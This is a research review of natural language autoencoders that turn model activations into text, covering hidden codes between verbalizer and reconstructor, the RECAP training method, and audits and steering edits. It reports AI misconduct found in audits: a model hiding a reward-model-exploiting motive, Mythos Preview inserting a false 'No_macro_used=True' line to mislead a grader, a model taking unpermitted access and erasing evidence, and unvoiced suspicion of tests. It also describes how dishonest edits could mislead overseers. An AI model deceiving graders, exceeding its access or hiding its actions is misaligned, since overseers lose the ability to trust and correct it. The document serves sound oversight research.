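It may be better to correct the explanation before editing it. Using the source text as a guide, the editor would first change "Berkeley" to "Cornell", and then write a second version with "Yale". The edit direction would be the reconstruction of the Yale version minus the reconstruction of the Cornell version, so it would subtract the right university. This would be easy to test against the uncorrected edit at the same steering strength. But it works only for claims that the editor can check against the source text. If an explanation wrongly describes the model as suspecting a test, the editor has nothing to correct it against.

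## Private codes between the two translators

Correcting a false claim before editing it helps only if the reconstructor interprets the corrected sentence as the editor does. Joint training doesn't require this, because it rewards the verbalizer and the reconstructor for working well together, which they can do with wording that misleads everyone else.

The philosopher David Lewis argued that a signal means whatever its sender and receiver have settled on. Two spies can agree that "the weather is fine" means "the bridge is guarded", and an eavesdropper who speaks perfect English will think they are discussing the weather. Neural networks can develop such conventions without anyone planning them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* traces the problem back to CycleGAN, an image translator from 2017 whose output images contained hidden information that helped it restore the originals.

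### A pair that swaps two words

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves that a reconstruction score can't detect a private code. Two words are enough to show why:

1. Start with an accurate pair. The target model has registered that even numbers earn a reward, and the verbalizer writes "even numbers are rewarded". The reconstructor turns this text into a vector close to the activation.
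2. Add a rule to the verbalizer that exchanges "reward" and "penalty", in all their forms, in everything it writes. For the same activation, it now writes "even numbers are penalized".
3. Add the same rule to the reconstructor, so that it exchanges the words back before doing anything else. It then processes "even numbers are rewarded" and produces the same vector as before.

If z is the original explanation, R the original reconstructor and σ the swap, the new reconstruction is

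R(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = R(z)

where σ⁻¹ undoes the swap. This holds for every activation, so the squared error, the cosine and the FVE all stay exactly the same. Meanwhile, a person reading the explanation learns the opposite of what the original pair wrote.

The proof covers any reversible rewriting, meaning any rule that never turns two different texts into the same one. A random rule of this kind would replace each explanation with an unrelated text without changing the score. Denamganaï also proves that reading the swapped text in ordinary English is equivalent to reading the original text with a swapped dictionary. What a person learns from an explanation depends on whether their dictionary matches the one the two translators share, and the score doesn't measure that.

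Even a very high reconstruction score therefore can't establish what an explanation means. But the proof doesn't show that training produces swapped pairs. Denamganaï acknowledges that higher scores might still correlate with more readable explanations among the pairs that training does produce.

The language penalty also gives training some protection that the score lacks. If the warm-started verbalizer would confidently write "rewarded", the penalty discourages a switch to "penalized". It offers less protection where the warm-started verbalizer was only guessing. If "Berkeley" and "Yale" were about equally likely, the two translators can use the choice between them as a signal with little penalty.

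### Rewriting the explanations

A code that depends on particular words should break when someone rewrites the text. In the swapped pair, the reconstructor's rule doesn't cover "punished", so if someone changed "penalized" to "punished", the reconstructor would take the new word literally and the reconstruction would get worse.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such a code in their Claude pairs. Paraphrasing, reordering or translating the explanations lowered the FVE only slightly, and these losses didn't grow during training. They probably would have grown if a code were developing. Only two rewrites lowered the FVE substantially. One compressed the explanation into a short summary, and the other removed contradictory claims to make it coherent.

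The researchers attribute both losses to missing information. That is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a code in the second case. A reconstructor might use contradictory wording that a human would dismiss as a mistake, and the loss may have grown late in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough optimisation would probably lead to hidden coding eventually, although they haven't observed it in their warm-started runs.

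Denamganaï predicted that a similar test on the released pair for Qwen2.5-7B would reveal a private dialect. In the test, a model that had not trained with the pair reworded explanations from 60 conversations. Damage was measured as the angle between the reconstructions before and after rewording, divided by the angle between the original reconstruction and one for a different conversation. The median damage was only 0.021, which contradicted the prediction. Shuffling the words raised the damage to 0.152, but this is weak evidence of a code because ordinary English also depends on word order.

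Two results suggest that the pair depends somewhat on its own wording. For the same amount of changed text, outside paraphrases did slightly more damage than substitutes the verbalizer ranked highly. About 5% of rewordings also scored above 0.25, even though a judge model had accepted them as equivalent, and a reader can't tell which ones will fail. Qwen2.5-7B itself wrote the rewordings, so tendencies it shares with the pair may have hidden some of the damage.

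A more basic limit of rewriting tests is that they detect codes in words but not in ideas. If a pair swapped the concepts of reward and penalty, including every synonym in every language, its explanations would still pass paraphrase and translation tests. Training seems unlikely to produce such a swap in language models already trained on the words' ordinary meanings, but ruling it out requires a check from outside the pair.

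### Codes in a toy world

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* tested for codes in a synthetic setting where the truth of every claim is known. A small model was trained on 120,000 template stories in which a named person is at a place with an object, then does some activity and finds something. Each of these five slots has 8 to 20 possible words. The activation comes from a point after the name, place and object but before the activity and the discovery, so it can't contain the last two, but the verbalizer still fills in all five slots.

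In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. This is how the explanation compared with the story, and how much the reconstruction score fell when each word in the explanation was changed:

| Slot | Story | Explanation | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

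The explanation scored 0.94, where 1 is perfect, although four of its five words were wrong. The word that mattered most, "paint", described something the story hadn't reached yet, and the only correct word hardly mattered.

A false word can help reconstruction without being a private code, because it may convey the topic to any reader, as "Bing Maps" did. The next test therefore scored the same explanations with an independent reconstructor trained without the pair's outputs.

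With an independent reconstructor, the share of claims in the slots with suspected codes that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims still affected it, so the independent reconstructor wasn't worse at everything. A second independent reconstructor, trained on differently phrased sentences, gave nearly the same results. Codes appeared in all five runs of the standard training, three on these stories and two on a separate set about a marketplace.

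In the toy setting, the activity and the ending have eight possible words each, so the pair can use them as a code for 64 different messages without making any true claim false. The invented names and quotations in real explanations could also carry a code. But real explanations aren't confined to a template, and a larger model has already learned much more English, so the five runs can't show how common codes are in the released pairs.

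### Trying another pair's reconstructor

Denamganaï ran a swap test on two of those pairs, for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B, using each pair's reconstructor on the other pair's explanations. The two models have different activation spaces, so Gemma's reconstructor can't rebuild a Qwen activation. Instead, the reconstructor turns the explanation and several short accounts of the conversation into vectors, and the test ranks the accounts by how close their vectors are to the explanation's. One account is true, and the others change one or two of its claims.

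If the explanations contain a private code, the reconstructor that trained with the verbalizer should rank the true account higher than an outside reconstructor does. The score is how much the explanation improves the ranking, where 0% means no better than using another conversation's explanation and 100% means a perfect ranking.

On Qwen's explanations, Qwen's own reconstructor did no better than Gemma's (a difference of −0.3 percentage points, 95% interval −7.4 to 6.8). On Gemma's explanations, Gemma's own reconstructor did 12.2 points better than Qwen's (interval 4.5 to 19.9). Denamganaï concludes that the Gemma pair relies on conventions an outsider misses. But when the true accounts were paraphrased, Qwen's reconstructor did 18 points better on Gemma's explanations than Gemma's own. This reversal remains unexplained.

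Another possibility is that Gemma's reconstructor is better at this task. Suppose it does 6 points better than Qwen's on any text, and each reconstructor also gains 6 points on explanations from its own pair. The two advantages would then cancel on Qwen's explanations and add to 12 points on Gemma's, almost exactly as observed. Gemma's reconstructor was also better than Qwen's at identifying which conversation a Qwen explanation described, and clearly better when the explanations were paraphrased. So both pairs may have a mild private code, rather than one having a code and the other none.

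Denamganaï also cites Audrey Anurin's finding that one model's reconstructor can still use another model's explanations, but with a loss equivalent to undoing roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Some of that improvement evidently doesn't transfer, though differences between the models could account for part of the loss.

A cleaner test could use the pair in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* that started from implausible summaries. That pair and the ordinary pair read the same model, so a researcher could give the first pair's explanations to the ordinary pair's reconstructor. If the reconstructor rebuilt the activations well, the few true words in the explanations would probably be enough. If it failed, a private code would become a much more likely explanation, although the unfamiliar content could also cause some of the loss.

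### RECAP

One possible remedy is to reward the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* tried this in two ways on the released Qwen pair. Both raised the reward, but in the independent audit only 2.0% and 2.5% of claims were grounded, compared with 2.1% before. The verbalizer had mostly learned to merge and rearrange its sentences.

RECAP, short for Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors, trains the target model instead of the translators. Someone first chooses the content that should stay readable, such as whether each of 64 words has appeared in the recent text. Small linear predictors, called heads, then learn to detect that content from the activation while the model learns to predict text:

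total loss = text-prediction loss + w × head loss

The weight w sets how much the heads' error counts in training. That error also updates the target model's parameters, which pushes the model to store the chosen content in a form that a linear predictor can read. The correct answers come from the text, so the model can't reduce the error just by being consistent with itself. In experiments that instead trained activations to resemble their own reconstructions, the model lost content that probes could previously read.

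The model could adapt to its heads just as a verbalizer adapts to its reconstructor, so the reported results come from new probes fitted after training.

In the toy world, RECAP worked almost perfectly. New probes read the chosen content without error in all five runs, new NLAs stated it correctly nearly every time, and no codes appeared. For Mia's story, the new explanation correctly gave the forest and the compass. It still invented an ending, but the reconstruction didn't depend on it. In a smaller test, making only one slot readable prevented codes in every slot, although the experimenter had expected them to move to the other slots.

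RECAP raised the text-prediction loss in the toy world by 0.001 nats, which lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 0.1% on average. On Pythia-160M with 64 words, the increase was 0.010 nats, which lowers the probability by about 1% and is too small to distinguish from zero. Probes for those words reached AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. Extending the method to 512 words raised the loss by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which lowers the probability by 13% to 18%.

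RECAP reduced false wording on Pythia but didn't eliminate it. Without RECAP, 48% of the words the verbalizer stated affected the reconstruction, but only 6% were true. With RECAP, those figures rose to 78% and 44%, and the gap between them shrank by only about a fifth.

The readability that RECAP adds also fades if training continues without the heads. In Pythia, most of it disappeared within 250 steps, but using the heads on every tenth step preserved much of it. The method can't be applied to a frozen model, and it covers only content that someone chose in advance. Within those limits, the Pythia tests show that someone can game a reconstruction score by editing the explanation, while an independent probe on the activation still detects the falsehood.

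However, a model doesn't necessarily use everything that can be read from its activations. Patching the activation barely changed Pythia's behaviour, so editing a fact that RECAP has made readable may not steer the model.

### What a code does to an edit

An edit in plain English moves the model as intended only if the reconstructor interprets plain English as people do. In the swapped pair, the target model has registered a reward for even numbers, but the explanation describes a penalty. An overseer who wants the model to expect a penalty would see nothing to change. One who wants it to expect a reward would change "penalized" to "rewarded". The reconstructor would then exchange the words in both texts, giving the edit direction

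Δ = R("even numbers are penalized") − R("even numbers are rewarded")

This pushes the model towards expecting a penalty, while the record of the edit shows the opposite.

Steering can expose such a reversal because the target model's behaviour doesn't depend on the pair's conventions. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty", Opus gave odd numbers more often. A pair that had swapped the two words would have pushed Opus further towards even numbers. In the VERS experiments, the sentence about double-checking made doubt more common and the sentence about continuing made it less common, again matching the ordinary English meaning. These results are evidence against a reversal of those words, but they don't show that the pair uses the rest of its vocabulary in the ordinary way.

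Codes like those in the toy world would be harder to spot than a clean reversal. Replacing "Mia" with another name might barely move the reconstruction. Replacing "paint" would move it more, but the resulting direction might be unrelated to painting. An editor who judged edits by the length of Δ would choose the wrong word to change.

The reconstructor from the end of the warm start could help check for a private code, because it has trained only on Claude's summaries and can't have learned a code that developed during joint training. An editor could compare the edit directions computed with this version and the jointly trained one. Close agreement would suggest that joint training hasn't changed how the reconstructor maps the edited words to activations. Disagreement would be harder to interpret, because the earlier version is also less accurate. Steering with each direction on a task where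 the edit has a known correct effect would help to show which one matches the English meaning of the edit.

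## What explanations have revealed to auditors and what they miss

An editor first needs an explanation that mentions something worth changing. Researchers at Anthropic have read explanations in safety audits of new models since Claude Opus 4.6. This has led them to faulty training data and to signs that a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. In experiments where the correct answers were known, however, explanations were much better for identifying what a text is about than for answering precise questions about the text or about why a model answered as it did.

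### Tracing strange behaviour to its cause

Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. One English message that mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian. The explanations described the user as a Russian speaker even at tokens before the word "vodka". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian.

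They then counted mentions of languages in the explanations of five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. The language of the eventual reply came up well before the model wrote anything in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The prompts gave little reason for such an early and persistent guess, so the researchers suspected that someone had translated foreign prompts in the training data into English and left the responses in the original language. They later found training examples of this kind. This is a good use of explanations because the researchers could check the lead without trusting the explanations themselves.

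In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the disagreement. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the problem and then relied on that result. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this account. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. An auditor who only searched the explanations for "deception" could have wrongly concluded that the deception was planned.

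In a more troubling example, Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, was told during training not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top. The explanations described this line as a way to mislead a grader, though the model's output never mentioned a grader.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) question how much explanations help find such causes. They described four behaviours from the Anthropic paper to two older Claude models, without their causes, and asked for five guesses at the cause of each. The behaviours were the language switching, the ignored tool, the planned rhyme, and a case where Opus kept writing a wrong answer that it had apparently memorised. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Opus 4.1 listed the faulty translations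 first in nine out of ten attempts.

The test may slightly overstate how well guessing works, since the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes. A list of guesses also leaves the auditor to work out which one is right. Karvonen and colleagues' point is that if a model can already suggest plausible causes, auditors mostly need help choosing between them, which requires more reliable explanations than brainstorming does. Explanations may still be useful for scanning many transcripts for something nobody was looking for.

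### Suspicion the model doesn't voice

A safety test is most informative when the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. In one test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus declined to do so, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But one explanation of its activations contained the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

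Nobody can look up what the model believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead made three changes that should raise or lower its suspicion, and checked whether the explanations followed:

1. They compared test transcripts with transcripts of ordinary use.
2. They steered the model towards or away from a representation of "this is a test".
3. They rewrote test prompts to look more realistic.

For each transcript, the researchers took explanations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses, and a grader model checked them for references to a test or benchmark. They counted a transcript as aware of being tested if at least one explanation contained such a reference. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

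The first comparison covered 16 tests, seven of alignment and nine of ability. On 10 of them, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. In ordinary sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, 2 of 50 transcripts counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treat this 4% as a rough noise level. With only 50 transcripts, however, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%, so a test just above 5% isn't clearly different from ordinary use.

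Steering had the expected effect on all six tests where the researchers tried it in both directions. They also looked at older audit transcripts from nine alignment tests. Awareness was almost absent from six of them to begin with. On the other three, stronger steering away from suspicion steadily reduced both measured and spoken awareness.

For the third comparison, Claude rewrote the prompts in eleven tests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences could be noise.

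Together, these results make it hard to argue that the explanations are unrelated to the model's state, but they are weaker evidence that the model believes it is being tested. A verbalizer that recovered only the format of the text would also mention tests less often when an exam question was rewritten as a chat message. Some explanations that counted as aware do little more than name the format, such as "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question", which refers to a well-known science benchmark. The steering experiment has a different weakness. It adds a "this is a test" vector to the same activations that the verbalizer then reads, so it is hardly surprising that the explanations mention a test. The drop in mentions under steering in the opposite direction is more informative, because it suggests that the model's own activations already contained something like that vector.

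The blackmail test was the only one in which the model voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and there the explanations showed suspicion less often than the model voiced it. Sampling explains part of this gap. If suspicion shows up at 1% of a response's tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens misses it 61% of the time. But explanations of the tokens right beside a spoken suspicion didn't mention it either.

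Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend the measure only for comparing tests or conditions. A rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. Šekrst and Geld add that the same difficulty affects most of what auditors want to find. Researchers know whether a model has a hidden aim only if they planted it themselves.

### A model trained to hide its motive

One such model at Anthropic was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit its reward model, the system that scores responses during training. Researchers first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford paper that listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring responses lower if they advise seeing a doctor. They then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

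The auditor, an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover the motive behind the odd habits: the model knew about these errors in reward models and was exploiting them. The agent could talk to the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the agent various combinations of NLA explanations, sparse autoencoder features, and a search tool for the training data.

With explanations, agents could find the motive without any training data, which they could not reliably do with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found explanations describing this as a known reward-model bias. Such explanations appeared most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. It didn't reliably help in any combination.

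Explanations also raised the success rate when agents could search all the training data. They made no difference when agents could search only the pretraining documents, because searching for "reward model" turned up the fake paper almost immediately. Agents did worse with the full data than with the pretraining documents alone because they expected the problem to come from later training and mostly searched there. So explanations helped when agents couldn't search or tended to search in the wrong place, but they didn't significantly increase the number of individual habits that agents found.

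This success depended on the choice of layer. The pair read a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research on the same kind of model had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from pairs trained at the usual depth, two-thirds of the way through the model, often mentioned individual biases but never the reward model. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would have no such research to guide the choice, and might well pick a layer where the explanations never mention the motive.

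The verbalizer was also a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights contained traces of the fake paper. It might have detected a chocolate recipe in the activation and supplied "known reward model bias" from memory. That would still help an auditor, but it would reveal something the model had learned rather than something it was representing at that moment. The results from the later layer count against this explanation, because a verbalizer with the same memory mentioned the individual biases there but didn't make the connection.

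### Whose knowledge the words contain

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether Patchscopes and the decoder from *LatentQA*, older tools for describing activations, add knowledge of their own. They did not study NLAs. They use "privileged information" to mean facts about a model that nobody could get by prompting it.

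A standard test of tools that explain activations asks for facts like the currency of the country named in the input. The LatentQA decoder got 64% of the questions right using activations from Llama 3.1 8B. The same Llama model also got 64% when given only the input text and the question. A tool can therefore do well on this test without revealing anything about the target model.

In a stricter test, they fine-tuned a target model on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and games. The tools had no prior information about these people, so correct answers had to come from the target's activations. Both tools scored zero on all six attributes.

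Li and colleagues then reversed the arrangement, so that the tool had information about the invented people and the target model didn't. A faithful tool should have scored zero again. The decoder answered 12% to 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes answered 24% to 50%. Lucky guesses may account for some of this, but the tools' answers evidently included information that the target model lacked.

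An NLA's verbalizer starts with the same knowledge as its target, which makes the problem harder to detect. If both models have learned that chocolate is on the list, an auditor can't tell from the explanation which one made the connection.

Fine-tuned copies of a model allow a better test, because the original verbalizer hasn't learned what the copy learned. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used unchanged verbalizers on twelve models fine-tuned to hint at the word "moon", "ship" or "snow" without ever writing it. The explanations stated the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. Since neither the transcript nor the verbalizer's training supplied the word, this is fairly good evidence that it came from the activations. But a verbalizer could also guess "moon" from hints about the night sky, so the hints need to be ruled out as a source.

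Bazzani and Mossing studied information that a model picks up from a text but reports badly, such as a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. They prompted Qwen3-8B for each of these in 32 wordings, giving it either the text or only explanations of a few activations from when it had processed that text. It did better with the explanations for almost every wording.

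Explanations can expose information that a model has but fails to give when asked. That information may also be in the text, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when it read the text directly. An auditor of a small model might therefore learn more by giving the transcript to a stronger model, but this isn't possible when auditing the strongest models.

In another of their tests, Qwen had to look up facts, find citations or check statuses when the information it needed was missing. The researchers kept the cases where it made something up and didn't admit it, which is close to what an overseer would want to catch. Some explanations from the invented passages referred to "mock license records" or "fake wallet audit results". Such signs appeared in only about 1% of explanations from honest transcripts. The detection rate varied too much between training runs to show which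 version of the verbalizer was best at detecting invented results.

### The right conversation, the wrong account

Denamganaï tested whether explanations can rule out a false account that is close to the true one, using the line-ups from the experiments on private codes. The test used about 95 conversations per model, with up to eight false accounts for each true one. For example, one true account described a "reality-shifting" adventure, and a false one called it "time-traveling". A judge model read the NLA's explanation and chose the account that matched it.

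The score is again the gain over an explanation from a different conversation, because the wording of the rivals can give them away:

gain = (A − F) / (1 − F)

A is the share of rivals that the judge ranks below the true account, and F is the same share with the mismatched explanation. For Qwen2.5-7B, A was 0.615 and F was 0.563, so the correct explanation gave the judge 12% of the possible improvement. These are the gains with the true account as first written and after rewording:

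| What the judge read | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Explanation, Gemma 3 12B | 26% | 25% |
| Transcript (Qwen's conversations) | 99.7% | 91.8% |

The judge did far better when the false accounts came from other conversations. With Qwen's explanations, it ranked the true account above 86% of them, compared with about 50% expected by chance. An explanation is usually enough to identify the conversation, but it gives little information about whether the adventure involved shifting realities or time travel.

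Denamganaï had predicted this from the training objective and concludes that private codes aren't the cause. Some of the missing detail may never have been easy to get from the activation. A linear probe on the activation gained only 17% with the original wording and showed no clear gain after rewording. Other ways of turning activations into text did no better. On Gemma, an activation oracle gave the judge a 19% gain, and the logit lens gave at most 7% on either model.

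The line-ups are a harsher test than an audit in one respect, because the judge gets a single explanation from a token near the end of the conversation, while auditors read many explanations and look for repeated themes. Auditors also have the transcript, which already answers every question in these line-ups. Explanations would be most valuable for questions that the transcript can't answer.

### Why the model gave that answer

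Denamganaï's second experiment addresses one of those questions. The same two models answered multiple-choice questions without writing out any reasoning, first with no hint and then with a hint pointing to one option. One hint gave a Stanford professor's opinion, and another was code that appeared to reveal how the answer would be graded. If the model switched to the hinted option, the hint had caused its answer. For comparison, Denamganaï also used the same hint to point to the option the model had already chosen without it. In both cases, the transcript contains a hint followed by the hinted letter, so only the run without a hint can distinguish them.

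A linear probe on the activation just before the answer could often distinguish the two cases, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.72 on the two question sets for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma (0.5 is chance). But none of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. Judges and other automated readers that used the explanations gained at most 8%.

A shortcut could have inflated such scores. The hints that changed an answer always pointed to wrong options, so anyone who knew the right answers could guess that a hint had changed the answer whenever it pointed to a wrong option. Denamganaï repeated the test on questions where this shortcut would not work. On one such set, the probe for Qwen still had an AUC of 0.84, with a wide interval from 0.67 to 0.96. The activation contained the information, but the verbalizer's explanation omitted it. The experiment covered only the token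 position where the probe worked best, so an explanation at another token might have included it.

Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B. The model processed 30 questions with a black square beside each correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. A judge used the explanation at the last square to estimate whether the square had caused the model's mistake. The judge's accuracy rose during the first 100 rounds of NLA training and then stopped improving, and none of their changes to the design helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. Denamganaï's probe shows that activations can contain some of this information, at least in other models and at a different token.

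Karvonen and colleagues tested the same ability on behaviour from real conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for the numbers a function could return in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the error to 1 response in 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

The researchers collected 1,294 proposed edits of this kind for Gemma, half of which changed the behaviour. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict which ones would, either from the transcript alone or with up to five calls to an interpretability tool. NLA explanations didn't help (they changed the agent's AUC by −0.012, which could be chance), and neither did activation oracles or sparse autoencoders. Allowing more calls or more tokens made no clear difference, and the agent got no benefit on Qwen3-8B either.

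The explanations usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it produced, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The agent had to infer the connection, and the explanations misled it about as often as they helped.

This seems to conflict with the successful audit of the model with a hidden motive. Karvonen and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a model to keep a secret puts something into its activations that appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can spot it. They say the cause of an ordinary behaviour is in the prompt, so an explanation that mentions it looks like any other description of the text. If they are right, explanations may account for everyday behaviour less well than audits of deliberately altered models suggest.

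Steering with an edited explanation could provide the missing causal test. The study excluded steering and all other interventions because intervening is close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict.

### Training verbalizers for audits

Bazzani and Mossing also tried to make explanations more useful to auditors. They combined the multilayer verbalizer and the attention module described earlier. After the usual 500 rounds of training, they ran 50 more in which a judge model rewarded claims that the text supported and penalised those it contradicted. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate. The only clear drawback was that the verbalizer became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected into the model.

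The accuracy reward worked badly when applied from the start. For the Korean language notice, the ordinary verbalizer had wrongly named UC Berkeley, and the version trained this way wrote "likely university setting", which is true but not much use to someone looking for a specific fact. The reward also doesn't cover claims about the model's inner state, which auditors most need to trust, because the judge was told to ignore anything it couldn't check.

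The combined version beat the original on most of the tests, except those about the blogger's age group and whether a hint had caused a mistake.

Longer training doesn't solve the problem either. It improves some test scores and lowers others, so no single stopping point is best for every audit. An auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for might do better to compare explanations from an early and a late version of the same verbalizer.

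### In recent system cards

Anthropic researchers continue to use NLAs in the audits behind its system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that it publishes with each major model. According to Bazzani and Mossing, explanations from the training of Claude Opus 4.8 revealed apparent reasoning about a grader in cases where neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. They also cite a case where an early version of Mythos Preview found a way to gain access rights it wasn't supposed to have, then removed the evidence. The explanations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. Karvonen and colleagues note that system cards present most findings of this kind with warnings about how far to trust the tools, because there is no known answer to check the findings against.

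*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a more ambitious measure from the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the evidence of test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

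The description refers to interpretability tools in general, so the 43% can't be treated as a result about NLAs. But a score of 6 requires a judgement about cause, and in the prompt-editing study, explanations, activation oracles and sparse autoencoders all failed to help with that kind of judgement. cheema also objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test is much more worrying than one that behaves the same, and the 43% doesn't distinguish between them.

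## Edited explanations as an interface for overseers

Someone who steers a deployed model may have to justify the edit months later, to a colleague or a regulator who wasn't there. An interface that other people can audit would have to meet six requirements:

1. The record states the whole intervention.
2. The stated change matches the real one.
3. Side effects are visible.
4. A second party can repeat the intervention and check it.
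5. Overseers can afford it.
6. It works on the version of the model that people actually use.

Good record-keeping can satisfy the first requirement and much of the fourth. The second and third are harder, because nobody can tell from reading the edit whether they are met.

### A log entry for the mouse edit

The simplest log of the rhyme experiment would show the explanation before and after editing. An auditor would find 22 replaced words in five paragraphs: "rabbit" changed to "mouse" 13 times, "carrot" to "cheese" 7 times and "habit" to "house" twice.

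This comparison already helps an auditor check the edit. The aim was to change the rhyme, so the auditor could ask why the editor also removed the carrots, which are in the prompt. The auditor might also notice that one of the new mice is still "hopping", a leftover from the rabbit. Nobody could raise either objection from the activation's several thousand numbers alone.

But the text comparison fills only one row of a complete entry. The others below follow the account that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published:

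| Item | Entry | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | Claude Opus 4.6, with the exact version | Another version may respond differently |
| Prompt | The first line of the couplet | Later tokens can still draw on "grab it" |
| Original explanation | All five paragraphs, as sampled | Another sample would give another vector |
| Text change | 22 replaced words | It shows what the editor intended |
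| Verbalizer and reconstructor | The exact checkpoint of each | Another reconstructor would turn the same words into another vector |
| Operation | Add the rescaled difference | Direct patching had no effect on Opus |
| Layer | The layer the pair reads | The plan may matter more at another layer |
| Token | The line break after the first line | Later tokens may not draw on a different position |
| Strength | 0.5 or more | "Rabbit" disappeared from the endings only in this range |
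| Result | About half the couplets changed as intended | Some of the others were partly incoherent |

The text comparison doesn't show how far an edit turns the activation, which also depends on the strength. The same 22 words could turn it by about 6 degrees at a strength of 0.1 or by 45 degrees at a strength of 1.

Records are also easy to lose. In *VERS*, Vitenko did not save the explanations behind the vector used in the main experiments. A rebuilt vector had a cosine similarity of 0.996 with the original, so the loss did little harm. But that vector averages 35 edits, which smooths out differences between samples, so a vector from a single edit might be much harder to recover.

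### Whether the stated change is the real one

The log has to contain the exact wording, though even a complete entry can mislead. A summary such as "told the model to continue" isn't enough to rebuild the vector, because paraphrases can produce different directions. At the average cosine between the directions from Vitenko's paraphrases, only 57% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

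Someone might also choose misleading wording on purpose. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, an adversary reworded explanations to game the reconstruction score, which removed about 87% of the penalty for false claims. Probes caught those claims only in the model with RECAP training. The experiment didn't involve steering, but a dishonest editor could search for a harmless-looking edit whose vector has a different effect.

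Comparing reconstructions before and after an edit doesn't settle the matter either. Denamganaï points out that the proof about private codes doesn't cover edited explanations, because the verbalizer didn't write them, so tests on edited text can provide information that the ordinary reconstruction score can't. But these tests only measure whether the reconstructor responds to the new words. To find out whether the response has the effect the words describe, someone has to steer the target model and observe its behaviour.

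The edited description also doesn't reveal side effects. The VERS template predicts that the model will go on to calculate a total, and nothing in it concerns Chinese. Yet the smallest model, steered at full strength, often switched into Chinese on competition problems. Other steering methods have made answers less relevant or less fluent, which their descriptions wouldn't reveal. The log therefore needs to include results from tasks that the edit isn't supposed to affect.

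Small losses in accuracy take a lot of testing to detect. Vitenko could measure the change in accuracy to within about 0.6 percentage points on 1,319 grade-school problems, with four attempts at each, and to within about 1.35 points on the 500 harder problems.

### Repeating someone else's edit

The reconstructor involves no sampling, so someone else with the two texts and the right checkpoint can recompute the edit direction and compare it with a saved copy, which is small (2,048 numbers for Qwen3-1.7B). The recomputed direction should match the saved one, apart from tiny numerical differences between machines.

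A match proves that the logged words produced the vector. An ordinary steering vector can't be checked this way, because anyone can attach any label to it. This is probably the best argument for using the method as an audit tool, although a match doesn't show that the words describe the vector's effect.

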